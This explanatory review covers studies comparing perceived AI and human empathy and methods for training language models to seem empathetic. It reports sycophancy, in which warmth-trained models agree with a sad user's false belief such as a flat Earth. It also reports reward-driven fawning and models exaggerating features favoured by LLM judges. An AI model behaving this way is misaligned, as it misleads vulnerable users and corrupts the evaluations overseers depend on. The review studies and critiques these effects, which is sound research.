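The choices and the ratings measure different things, though Wenger and colleagues call the pattern a paradox. Participants chose before reading anything, so their choices reflect what they expected or whom they wanted to hear from, while their ratings reflect the text they got. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed readers both replies with accurate labels and asked which better addressed the experience, readers picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time against laypeople and 62 per cent against crisis-line volunteers. Those readers were judging replies to someone else, but the comparison suggests that people who would choose a human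 in advance might still prefer the AI's text.

The ratings in the choice experiments are also biased, because participants rated replies only from sources they had chosen. The comparison in the fourth experiment uses ratings from 119 people who received one reply of each kind. It leaves out those who chose a human every time, who might have liked the AI's replies least.

### When people talk to the chatbot

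*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest result in favour of humans. The study analysed 155 conversations about news articles, with the same basic set-up as *Empathic Conversations*. In 96 of them, one partner was a chatbot instructed to act like a highly empathetic person. Participants rated their partner afterwards.

| Rating of the partner | Human | Chatbot |
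|---|---|---|
| Had "genuine empathy" (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Shared the participant's emotions (0 to 4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Saw the participant's point of view (0 to 4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Identified with the situation in the article (0 to 4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

Participants felt as close to the chatbot as to a person. In the 2024 part of the data, which also recorded conversation quality, they rated conversations with the chatbot higher in statistical models that accounted for perceived empathy or closeness. The chatbot's advantage was largest when people saw little empathy in their partner. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expect less empathy from a chatbot and so mind its absence less. The chatbot also had access to the full article, which may have made it a better partner for discussing the news.

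### Why the results conflict

These studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Source | More empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | Outside readers | One reply | Hidden | AI |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Outside readers | One reply | Hidden or shown | AI, by less when shown |
| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | One reply | True or false label | Equal with true labels (feeling heard) |
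| Wenger and colleagues, experiment 4 | Recipients | One reply | Shown | AI, slightly |
| Liu and colleagues | Conversation partners | A whole chat | "Bot:" before each message | Human |

Knowing the source is the best-tested explanation, because researchers assigned the labels at random, but its effect seems too small to account for the reversal. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, disclosing the source reduced AI's lead by about 10 per cent of the scale's range. The reversal, from AI's lead in those experiments when sources were hidden to the chatbot's deficit in live conversations, is a shift of about 40 per cent of the range. This comparison is rough, because the scales differ and a label may matter more to someone in a conversation than to an outside reader.

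The chatbots' messages themselves may also have been less empathetic. GPT-4o rated the partners in the live conversations without being told which were chatbots, and gave humans 4.98 and chatbots 4.10. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o may have recognised some of the chatbots and its scores hardly correlated with participants' ratings (r = 0.07).

Being the recipient may narrow the gap but doesn't reverse the result on its own, since recipients of a single labelled reply still rated AI as equal or slightly better. The third choice experiment reused replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. People who imagined themselves in the situation rated AI higher by 3 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 7 to 10 per cent among outside readers who knew the source. This comparison is only suggestive because the participants and questions also differed.

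The choice of human writers affects the size of the gap. In the first two choice experiments, five research assistants wrote 40 replies each. When the researchers switched to selected human replies, AI's lead fell from 0.83 to 0.18. But half of the new situations were happy ones, where AI has a smaller advantage, so better human writing may explain only part of the fall.

None of the experiments compares AI with a friend or partner. The nearest evidence is from medicine. In two of the 15 studies reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues, professionals answered their own patients and had access to the patients' records. One study favoured AI and the other favoured the human dermatologists. Two studies are too few to settle whether a relationship helps, but the daughter's friend might have known her father and could draw on that in a reply, which a stranger couldn't do.

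Researchers have only partly tested the effect of length. In one of the medical studies, full ChatGPT replies scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but brief ones did not. Llama did better than the freelancers with shorter replies, so a model can score higher without writing more. The chatbot in the live conversations could write at most two sentences at a time, which left little room for the template's paraphrasing, validation and advice. Those conversations don't show how it would have done without the limit.

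The age of the models does not explain this conflict well. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 that took part in 77 of the 96 chatbot conversations, so the same model seemed more empathetic than people in single replies but less so in conversation. Among the medical studies, GPT-4's average lead over professionals was 1.03 and GPT-3.5's was 0.51, but the difference was not statistically significant. Today's models are much more capable than either and may do better in long conversations.

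The remaining explanation is something about the conversation itself, but there are only guesses about what. Gueorguieva and colleagues suspect that a template that seems thoughtful once may become predictable by the tenth message. The topic may also matter, because participants were discussing strangers in the news and had little need of comfort. Another possibility is the wording of the main question, which asked whether the partner had "genuine" empathy. Someone could deny that to any machine, however well it wrote. The other ratings fit this last explanation, because the chatbot's deficit was smallest for seeing the participant's point of view and largest for sharing emotions. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to discuss their own troubles with a person or a chatbot, for one message or twenty, with the source hidden or shown.

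### What this means for training

Blind ratings of single replies are a natural training target, but they may not predict how users feel after a long conversation with something they know is a machine.

A developer usually wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, and users know that both are AI. If the AI label lowers both versions' ratings equally, blind readers will still pick the better one. But they may pick the wrong one if the label lowers ratings for some kinds of reply more than others. For example, if the new version writes "My heart aches for you" more often, blind readers might rate it higher for sharing the feeling, while users who know it is an AI might find the phrase hollow. The large deficit for shared emotions in the live conversations makes this plausible, although no study here compares two versions of a chatbot in this way.

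Ratings of single replies could also favour formulaic replies. If most readers like a reply that paraphrases, validates and then advises, training will make that sequence more common, and raters who see one reply at a time won't notice the repetition. To check, developers could randomly assign users to the old or new version for several weeks, much as SENSE-7 did with its four chatbots, and ask them to rate whole conversations at the start and end of that period. If the new version's lead faded as users got to know it, the blind ratings would have overstated the improvement.

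## How are language models trained to seem more empathetic?

Researchers first trained models to copy comforting replies that people had written. Later they trained them to copy the replies of larger models, taught them to tell better replies from worse ones, and rewarded them for high empathy scores. LLM judges and simulated users gradually took over most of the rating, so many of the reported gains are not based on human judgement.

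### Copying people

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) worried that models trained on internet discussions might learn to respond callously. To collect better examples, they hired 810 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose an emotion word, such as "proud" or "devastated", and described a time they had felt that way. The worker then told the story in a short chat with a second worker, who saw neither the emotion word nor the description. The resulting dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.3 messages of about 15 words each.

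The model had already learned to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Rashkin and colleagues fine-tuned it to make the listeners' actual replies more likely. If x is the conversation so far and the listener's reply consists of the words y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, the loss that training reduces is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)]

p is the probability that the model assigns to each word, based on everything before it. The loss would be 0 if the model assigned a probability of 1 to every word in the examples. The formula doesn't measure empathy, so the model becomes more empathetic only to the extent that the examples are empathetic.

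Crowdworkers then rated the replies from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) on understanding of the speaker's feelings, relevance, and fluency.

| Who or what wrote the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Human listener | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

An hour of fine-tuning on one graphics processor halved the gap in empathy between the model and people. When a speaker said that someone had come to their door with a gun, the original model answered, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not," while the fine-tuned model answered, "Oh no! What did you do?" Relevance improved even more than empathy, so part of the gain in empathy may have come from replies simply making sense.

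The researchers also tested a model that picks its reply from a stock of existing messages. When they replaced its Reddit messages with ones from EmpatheticDialogues, its empathy rating rose from 2.82 to 3.45 without further training. Fine-tuning then raised it to 3.76. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from changing the messages the model could choose from.

The same data can make a more recent model worse. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on human replies from EmpatheticDialogues. Its overall score on EQ-Bench3, where an LLM judge scores emotional intelligence in difficult social situations, fell from 60.1 to 38.2 out of 100. Its score for seeming human also fell, from 10.2 to 4.5 out of 20, although people had written all the training examples.

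Wang and colleagues blame the uneven quality of the human replies and the limited range of situations. Length probably matters too, because the model had just learned to answer in about 15 words and the test requires much longer answers. The judge may also favour the style of other language models, and no people rated this version. The starting model had also changed. Imitating a crowdworker's kind sentence could greatly improve a model trained on Reddit, but today's chatbots already write single replies that readers usually find more empathetic than people's.

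### Copying larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on replies from GPT-4o-mini, its score for warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, but its overall score slipped from 60.1 to 58.8. (Other researchers have fine-tuned models on chat logs rewritten in a warmer tone, mainly to see what happens to accuracy.)

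Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*. They started with 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, each with one reply from a person and one from each of four large models. People had rated every reply as bad, okay or good. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned small models on the good replies. In others, GPT-4o first rewrote a reply to make it more empathetic. The researchers instructed it, for example, to show more understanding of the speaker's point of view or to share the speaker's feelings more.

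GPT-4o then compared replies from the fine-tuned and original versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 56 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the instructions and on whether the rewritten replies had come from people or from GPT-4o. These judgements may have been biased towards the fine-tuned model, because GPT-4o had also been used to train it. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no part in the training, preferred one fine-tuned model in 90.0 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred the same model in 56.4 per cent.

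A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so a model that is very slightly better every time wins 100 per cent of comparisons. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they still need human ratings.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Imitation gives a model examples of good replies but none of replies to avoid. Preference optimisation provides both, and *EmPO* (2024) applied it to empathetic replies. Xie and colleagues used the most common version, direct preference optimisation, after imitation.

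Each training item consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. An older approach trains a reward model on such pairs and then uses its scores for reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the direct method does without the reward model and adjusts the language model itself. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

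- π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply.
- π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before this step, gives to the same reply. The ratio π/π_ref is therefore above 1 if training has made the reply more likely.
- β controls how much a change in these ratios affects the loss. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, using σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

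At the start, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls only to 0.63. If it makes the preferred reply 100 times as likely and the rejected one a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to 0.34. A small β thus lets the model move far from where it started. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even if the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

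*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this method is simple to use because the model does not have to write any replies during training. For the same reason, what the model learns depends on the pairs it is given. Xie and colleagues first used pairs in which people had rated a human reply as bad or okay and a language model's reply as good. In one pair, the speaker's Taco Bell bag had split and dropped the food on the ground. The rejected human reply, a joke that some people would surely prefer, begins "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", while GPT-4's begins "I'm really sorry to hear about your tacos."

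In this set, a language model wrote every preferred reply and a person wrote every rejected one. A model trained on it could therefore reduce the loss by learning to sound like a language model, whether or not that made it more empathetic. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) has a similar problem. The rejected replies are doctors' originals, and the preferred ones are versions modified to be more soothing. If a modified version left out a warning, training would favour leaving it out as well as the more soothing tone.

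The biggest gains came when Xie and colleagues removed people from the process. GPT-4o wrote a reply and then improved it, and the researchers treated the improved version as the preferred one. The best Llama model trained this way beat the original 92.8 per cent of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 99.2 per cent when Gemini was. Gemini also judged the best small models better than GPT-4o, which had produced their training data. The small models may have learned to exaggerate the features that LLM judges favour. Only human readers could settle whether they had.

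### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

Several of the reinforcement learning methods below use group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same message. Training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*RLVER* (2025) takes the score from a simulated user. A language model plays someone with a problem, chats with the model being trained, and keeps track of how the character feels. Training favours conversations that leave the character feeling better. People don't have to rate the conversations, so the developer can train the model on as many as it can afford to run.

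The title calls these emotion rewards "verifiable". The simulator is meant to produce them consistently, but consistency does not show that a real person would feel the same way. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes empathetic dialogue as inherently non-verifiable, because no reply is uniquely correct.

*RLVER* reports that a medium-sized model trained this way matches leading commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark and keeps its general reasoning ability. But the benchmark and the training simulator come from the same earlier project, so the model was trained on something very close to the test. On EQ-Bench3, Wang and colleagues found that it scored 61.8 and the original Qwen model scored 60.1. The original reached 61.6 on the best of eight runs, so the gain is barely larger than chance could produce.

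### Scoring both sides of the exchange

Wang and colleagues based their own reward on Barrett-Lennard's three phases of empathy. The model first writes a private analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives four scores:

- *Resonation* is how well the analysis captures the user's feelings and their causes.
- *Expression* is how well the reply conveys that understanding.
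- *Reception* is how supported the user would probably feel.
- *Quality* is how clear, concise and accurate the reply is, and how free of repetition and flattery.

After converting each score to a number between 0 and 1, they combine the first three in a harmonic mean and subtract a penalty for poor quality:

reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) − 0.5 × (1 − quality)

(A further penalty applies to very long replies.) Suppose the daughter writes about the month when she put off visiting her father. The model writes three replies, and the judge scores them like this:

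| Reply | Resonation | Expression | Reception | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. You're such a wonderful, caring person." | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| "It sounds as if that month weighs on you as much as losing him." | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| "He knew you loved him, and he forgave you for that month." | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

For the first reply, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.25 + 1/1 + 1/0.75) = 0.47, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.22. The ordinary average of the three empathy scores is 0.67 for both the first and second replies, but the first has a lower harmonic mean because of its low score for understanding.

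The average reward is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the first reply is 1.41 standard deviations below average, the second is 0.69 above and the third is 0.72 above. Training would encourage the third reply slightly more than the second, even though the third makes an unverifiable claim about whether the father forgave her. The judge could lower the quality score further for that claim, but accuracy is only one part of quality, and the penalty can never exceed 0.5.

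This method, also called PERM, raised Qwen's overall score on EQ-Bench3 from 60.1 to 66.6. Removing the quality penalty reduced the overall score to 64.9 but increased the warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1. With little or no penalty, the model drifted towards ingratiating replies that did not address the user's problem. An LLM judge's empathy score can evidently reward fawning unless another part of the formula penalizes it.

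Rewarding deep analysis may also encourage the model to find feelings that are not there. In one example, a mother says that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The original model responds cheerfully in about 60 words. The PERM model uses about 150, calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and tells her she deserves the peace. Wang and colleagues consider this better because a stay-at-home mother is probably tired, but she might just be enjoying the quiet.

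People preferred the PERM model's replies overall. In a blind test with 68 participants, it beat the original model on empathy in 62.5 per cent of comparisons using situations from EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8 per cent using situations from EQ-Bench3. The results were weaker against a version of Qwen trained with a general-purpose reward model, which predicts which answers people will like on any topic. PERM won 66.7 per cent of those empathy comparisons for EQ-Bench3 but 50 per cent for EmpatheticDialogues. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of a 70 per cent preference fits only the EQ-Bench3 results.

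### Spreading credit over a conversation

PERM trains on single replies. A reward for a whole conversation has a different drawback, since it doesn't identify which replies helped. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, try to solve this with simulated users from *EMPA*, the benchmark whose judges were tested on hollow replies. The simulated user has three kinds of unmet need: to be understood, to have their feelings accepted, and to regain a sense that they can act. An LLM judge updates these after every reply. If x, y and z are the remaining needs, the user's distance from being fully supported is

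distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

The immediate reward for a reply is the distance before it minus the distance after it. A user whose needs are (3, 4, 0) is at a distance of 5. If a reply fully meets the first need, the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. If the reward were based only on the distance after the reply, a good reply in a difficult conversation would get a low reward because the user would still be far from satisfied.

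Some replies help only later. Suppose the model asks the daughter, "What was he like?" The question does not reduce the distance at first, but her answer allows the next two replies to reduce it by 2 and then 3. MICA adds up these rewards, discounting them by 5 per cent per turn, so the question's total reward is 0 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 3 = 4.61.

MICA judges a reply's total reward by running four conversations from the same starting point and comparing their totals at the same turn. It also compares the reply's immediate reward with the immediate rewards across all four conversations, and weights the two comparisons equally. A useless reply followed by two good ones still gets some undeserved credit, which comparing only four conversations may not remove.

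MICA raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on EMPA from 15.7 to 58.2. A standard training method, using the same rewards combined into one score per conversation, raised it only to 28.2, so crediting individual replies seems to help a lot with this task. On EQ-Bench, which the training had not imitated, MICA raised the score only from 54.5 to 55.8.

MICA's training used Qwen3-235B as the judge, whereas EMPA normally uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the EMPA score by less than 3 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular judge. But all the judges followed EMPA's definition of what users need, so changing the judge wouldn't show whether that definition is wrong. Three of MICA's developers also worked on EMPA.

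### Changing the criteria from turn to turn

Someone who has just received bad news may want comfort at first and advice an hour later, so Huang and colleagues have a separate model write new scoring criteria before each reply. This model divides the criteria into cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (helping the user move forward) and gives each a weight. The reward is the weighted average of the scores.

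One of their examples involves a user with a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The model gave proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive empathy 0.30 and affective empathy 0.25. The reply's average scores were 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5. The total is

0.45 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.25

With equal weights it would have been 3.17. This difference is small, but such differences add up over training. On SentientBench, the full method scored 91.4 out of 100, compared with 64.2 for a version with equal weights and 41.6 for a version that used the same six criteria at every turn.

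This method, CARE, gives people a larger role than the other reward methods do. The model that writes the criteria learned first from 1,500 examples written by another language model, then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. On 166 new pairs, an LLM judge using the model's criteria favoured the reply people preferred 59.4 per cent of the time and the other reply 29.1 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. Before training, the figures were 49.3 and 36.8 per cent.

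CARE can replace the reward in either earlier method, and the version built on RLVER is called CARE(R). Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology read conversations and chose among three models' next replies, without knowing which model wrote which. Excluding ties, they chose CARE(R) 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER 24.6 per cent and MICA 23.9 per cent.

CARE(R) clearly won, but it may have had an advantage because the conversations came from the same collection as its preference data. The tie between RLVER and MICA is more surprising, because LLM judges scored MICA far higher on SentientBench, by 79.0 to 46.5 in one case. MICA's advantage might be in planning over many turns, which a test of single replies wouldn't measure, or the judges may have rewarded something that people don't value.

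CARE(R) also shows that a model can score higher on emotional intelligence but lower on warmth. When GPT-5.5 judged EQ-Bench3, the overall score rose from 32.1 to 37.7, but warmth fell from 9.7 to 7.8 out of 20. The other two judges gave slightly higher warmth scores than before.

### Starting from users' own ratings

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, used the SENSE-7 conversations. Users had rated the chatbot and had also reported beforehand how much empathy they wanted. Users wanted much more empathy when discussing a distressing situation than when learning a skill, so the researchers trained the chatbot to match its tone to the task.

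The researchers grouped the tasks into four clusters, and two of them wrote a description of suitable empathy for each cluster. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's side of real and invented conversations to fit these descriptions. The researchers then trained four "empathetic expert adapters" by imitation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

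The users' ratings therefore influenced the researchers' target, but the model learned from GPT-4o's text. To test the adapted chatbot, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the ratings and used it to estimate how users would rate the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between desired and perceived empathy fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

The first figure comes from real users, but the second is a reward model's prediction. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with actual ratings, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. The model was also trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, so it may be less reliable for the new style.

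The separate scores for each task are even less independent, because the reward models that produce them were trained to score conversations higher when GPT-4o had rewritten them to fit the descriptions, and the adapters were trained to produce such conversations. For distressing and personal topics, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.27 to 0.87. This shows that the adapter learned the intended style, though users may not like it.

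Putting the same descriptions in the chatbot's instructions instead of training it produced a score of 0.66. That effect faded as the conversation grew longer, while the adapters maintained the style over ten turns. A developer who tests only the first reply could easily miss this difference.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Huang and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same three benchmarks, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B. These are the scores when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge:

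| Model | SentientBench | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
| PERM | 9.3 | 47.1 | 14.5 |
| RLVER | 53.1 | 44.0 | 14.7 |
| MICA | 83.5 | 51.9 | 28.1 |
| CARE(R) | 98.9 | 59.6 | 83.5 |

Training with RLVER greatly raised scores on SentientBench, which resembles its training, but hardly raised them elsewhere. PERM, which was trained on single replies, raised scores somewhat on EQ-Bench3 but helped little in long conversations. If both methods had taught a general skill, the gains should have been broader. MICA and CARE(R) raised scores on all three tests, which is better evidence of a general skill, at least as rated by LLMs.

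The measured gain depends heavily on which model judges the responses and which paper reports the result. CARE(R) scored 95.8 on EMPA when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge and 38.4 when GPT-5.5 was, although it ranked first with both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score may be higher partly because a smaller DeepSeek model supplied the scores during training. For MICA, Zhang and colleagues report 58.2 on EMPA, about twice what Huang and colleagues found when they reproduced the method, although both papers give the original model nearly the same score. The reproduction may have used different training settings.

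### Who confirmed the gains, and did anyone check the facts?

| Method | Judge of the main results | What human raters found | Tests of other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Crowdworkers | Better than the original model | Relevance, fluency |
| Distillation and preference pairs | GPT-4o and Gemini | – | – |
| RLVER | Simulated users | Level with MICA | General reasoning |
| PERM | LLM judge | Better than the original model | Fluency, following the user's intent |
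| MICA | Simulated users and LLM judges | Level with RLVER | – |
| CARE(R) | Simulated users and LLM judges | Better than RLVER and MICA | Coding, maths, following instructions |
| Expert adapters | The researchers' own reward models | – | – |

Human raters confirmed an improvement over the original model for only two of the seven methods, EmpatheticDialogues and PERM. Annotators preferred CARE(R) to two rivals, but they did not see replies from the original model, so their choices do not measure how much any of the three gained from training.

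In all of these human tests, outsiders judged individual replies. No test included judgments from the person who needed support, or had people talk to the trained model for a whole conversation. Ratings of single replies may overstate what a user would notice, as the live conversations about news articles suggest.

None of the main evaluations measures whether what the trained model tells users is true. PERM mentions factual accuracy in its reward but does not test the trained model for it separately. CARE(R) comes closest to checking for side effects, and its training evidently didn't damage the models in general. Across four Qwen models, coding scores rose by an average of 5.8 points, maths scores stayed about the same, and results for following instructions were mixed.

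But maths problems don't test whether a model stays accurate when a grieving user hopes for a particular answer. A model could solve them correctly and still tell the daughter that antibiotics would have cured her father's influenza, if she seemed to believe it. To check for this, researchers would have to ask the original and trained models the same factual questions, both on their own and in messages from someone who is upset or mistaken.

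## Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, then asked each original model and its warm version the same factual questions. On plain questions, the warm versions gave about 7 more wrong answers per 100. The gap was wider on average when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief, but results varied a good deal across the five models.

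### Making the models warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues removed unsafe content, sorted the rest by type (such as factual questions, creative writing and advice), and sampled equally from each type. They included conversations where ChatGPT had refused a request, so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. The final set contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

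GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to be warmer. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to make each reply sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we", but keep every fact. For example, "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so cook the pasta for longer" might become "Cooking up there can be so frustrating! Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so let's give that pasta a bit longer."

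The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. A sample of that size would reveal frequent distortions, but if 2 per cent of the replies had lost or changed a fact, it would include none of them more than a third of the time.

The five models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 and are far less capable than current models. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the warm replies. They made ten passes through the data, called epochs, and saved copies of the model along the way. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs and then levelled off, so they used the copy from the end of the second epoch as the warm model.

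### What the warmth score measures

To track warmth during training, the researchers used SocioT, a measure from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*. It relies on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how probable a text is as the words of a warm speaker (a friend, lover, mentor or idol) and of a cold one (a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator):

warmth = log [P(text, warm speakers) / P(text, cold speakers)]

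Suppose GPT-2 assigns "I'm so glad you asked!" twice the probability after "My friend said" that it does after "The stranger said". If the measure used only those two phrases, the score would be log 2, or 0.69. A text that is equally probable after both scores 0, and one that is more probable after "The stranger said" has a negative score. The measure uses only a text's first 300 characters. The warm models' replies in the accuracy tests averaged 734 characters, so the score for a reply of that length would mostly reflect its opening, where expressions of sympathy tend to come.

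To check the measure, Cheng and colleagues had four students judge whether 60 chatbot outputs and 60 texts from the web came from a warm or a cold source. The students agreed moderately (a kappa above 0.4), and the texts most of them called warm scored higher on average. This test was fairly easy to pass, because the students knew the project and the researchers had picked texts from across the range of scores.

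A text's topic can also affect its score. One high-scoring example, "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?", mentions a friend but isn't especially warm. This matters less here because the original and trained models answered the same 1,500 prompts. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies, and the raters perceived the trained models as warmer too.

None of this is a rating of perceived empathy in individual replies. SocioT measures whether a text resembles the words of a friend, so a cheerful reply to the news of a death could score well without showing any understanding. Nor does a high score mean that people like the reply, since people tended to prefer the less warm response in the five preference datasets Cheng and colleagues analysed. The experiment is still relevant to perceived empathy because the rewriting instructions included empathy with the user's particular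 situation, but it doesn't show how much the training increased perceived empathy.

### The questions

The researchers tested accuracy on four sets of questions with known answers:

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
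| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 500 | 8.6 |

The researchers reworded the medical questions so that the patient was a relative of the user, and the models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the models and question sets, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

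GPT-4o marked each reply by comparing it with the right answer and a wrong one. Two of the researchers also marked 235 replies. According to the preprint, GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90 per cent of the time and with the other 86 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time. Marking errors would distort the comparison between versions of a model only if they favoured one version. The marking instructions were lenient because a reply counted as correct if any part of it matched the right answer. A warm reply that gave the right answer and then cast doubt on it could be marked correct, so the scores may understate the harm.

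The researchers also asked each question with an added statement about the user's feelings (happy, sad or angry), relationship to the model (close to it, admiring it or giving it orders), or stakes (high or low). They tested these eight contexts and the plain version with and without a false belief, which gave 18 conditions and 439,792 scored replies across all ten models. With so many replies, the average differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they come from only five pairs of models and 1,625 questions, so they are a weaker guide to how another model would react.

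### One question in four versions

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who asks whether the Earth is flat. The original model answers that it's a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy that the user feels down and agrees that the Earth is flat. The table shows how such a question changes between conditions. The error rates are simple averages over the five models and four question sets, calculated from figures in the preprint.

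| Condition | Example | Original models' errors | Warm models' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Is the Earth flat?" | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| Sad | "I'm feeling down about everything lately. Is the Earth flat?" | 19.3% | 30.6% |
| False belief | "Is the Earth flat? I think it is." | 23.5% | 32.1% |
| Sad, with false belief | "I'm feeling down about everything lately. Is the Earth flat? I think it is." | 24.2% | 38.9% |

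When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rates rose by about 5 percentage points, while the original models' rates barely changed. Similarly, in the researchers' statistical analysis, the gap between the warm and original models' error rates grew from 7.43 points on plain questions to 11.9 when the user was sad. Anger, happiness and closeness did not change the gap significantly, but it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

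When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', on average across all the contexts. In the preprint's version of the analysis, the gap was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points reflect the warm models' greater tendency to agree with users' false beliefs.

The paper also reports that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief. That figure seems to include errors they would have made anyway. In the false-belief conditions, the average error rate rose from about 24 per cent for the original models to about 35 per cent for the warm ones, a relative increase of just over 40 per cent.

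The averages also hide large differences between models. This table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate:

| Model | Plain | Sad | False belief | Sad, with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
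| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Warmth training increased errors for every model and condition, but the increase was larger with a sad user than on plain questions for only three models, the two Llama models and Qwen. For Mistral Small and GPT-4o, it was smaller. The finding that warm models do worst with vulnerable users therefore depends on those three models. GPT-4o was the most accurate model before warmth training and had the smallest increases in errors when users were sad. More capable models may be more resistant, but one model is little evidence for that, and the researchers also trained GPT-4o differently. They adjusted all of its weights through OpenAI's service, but trained only small adapters for the other four.

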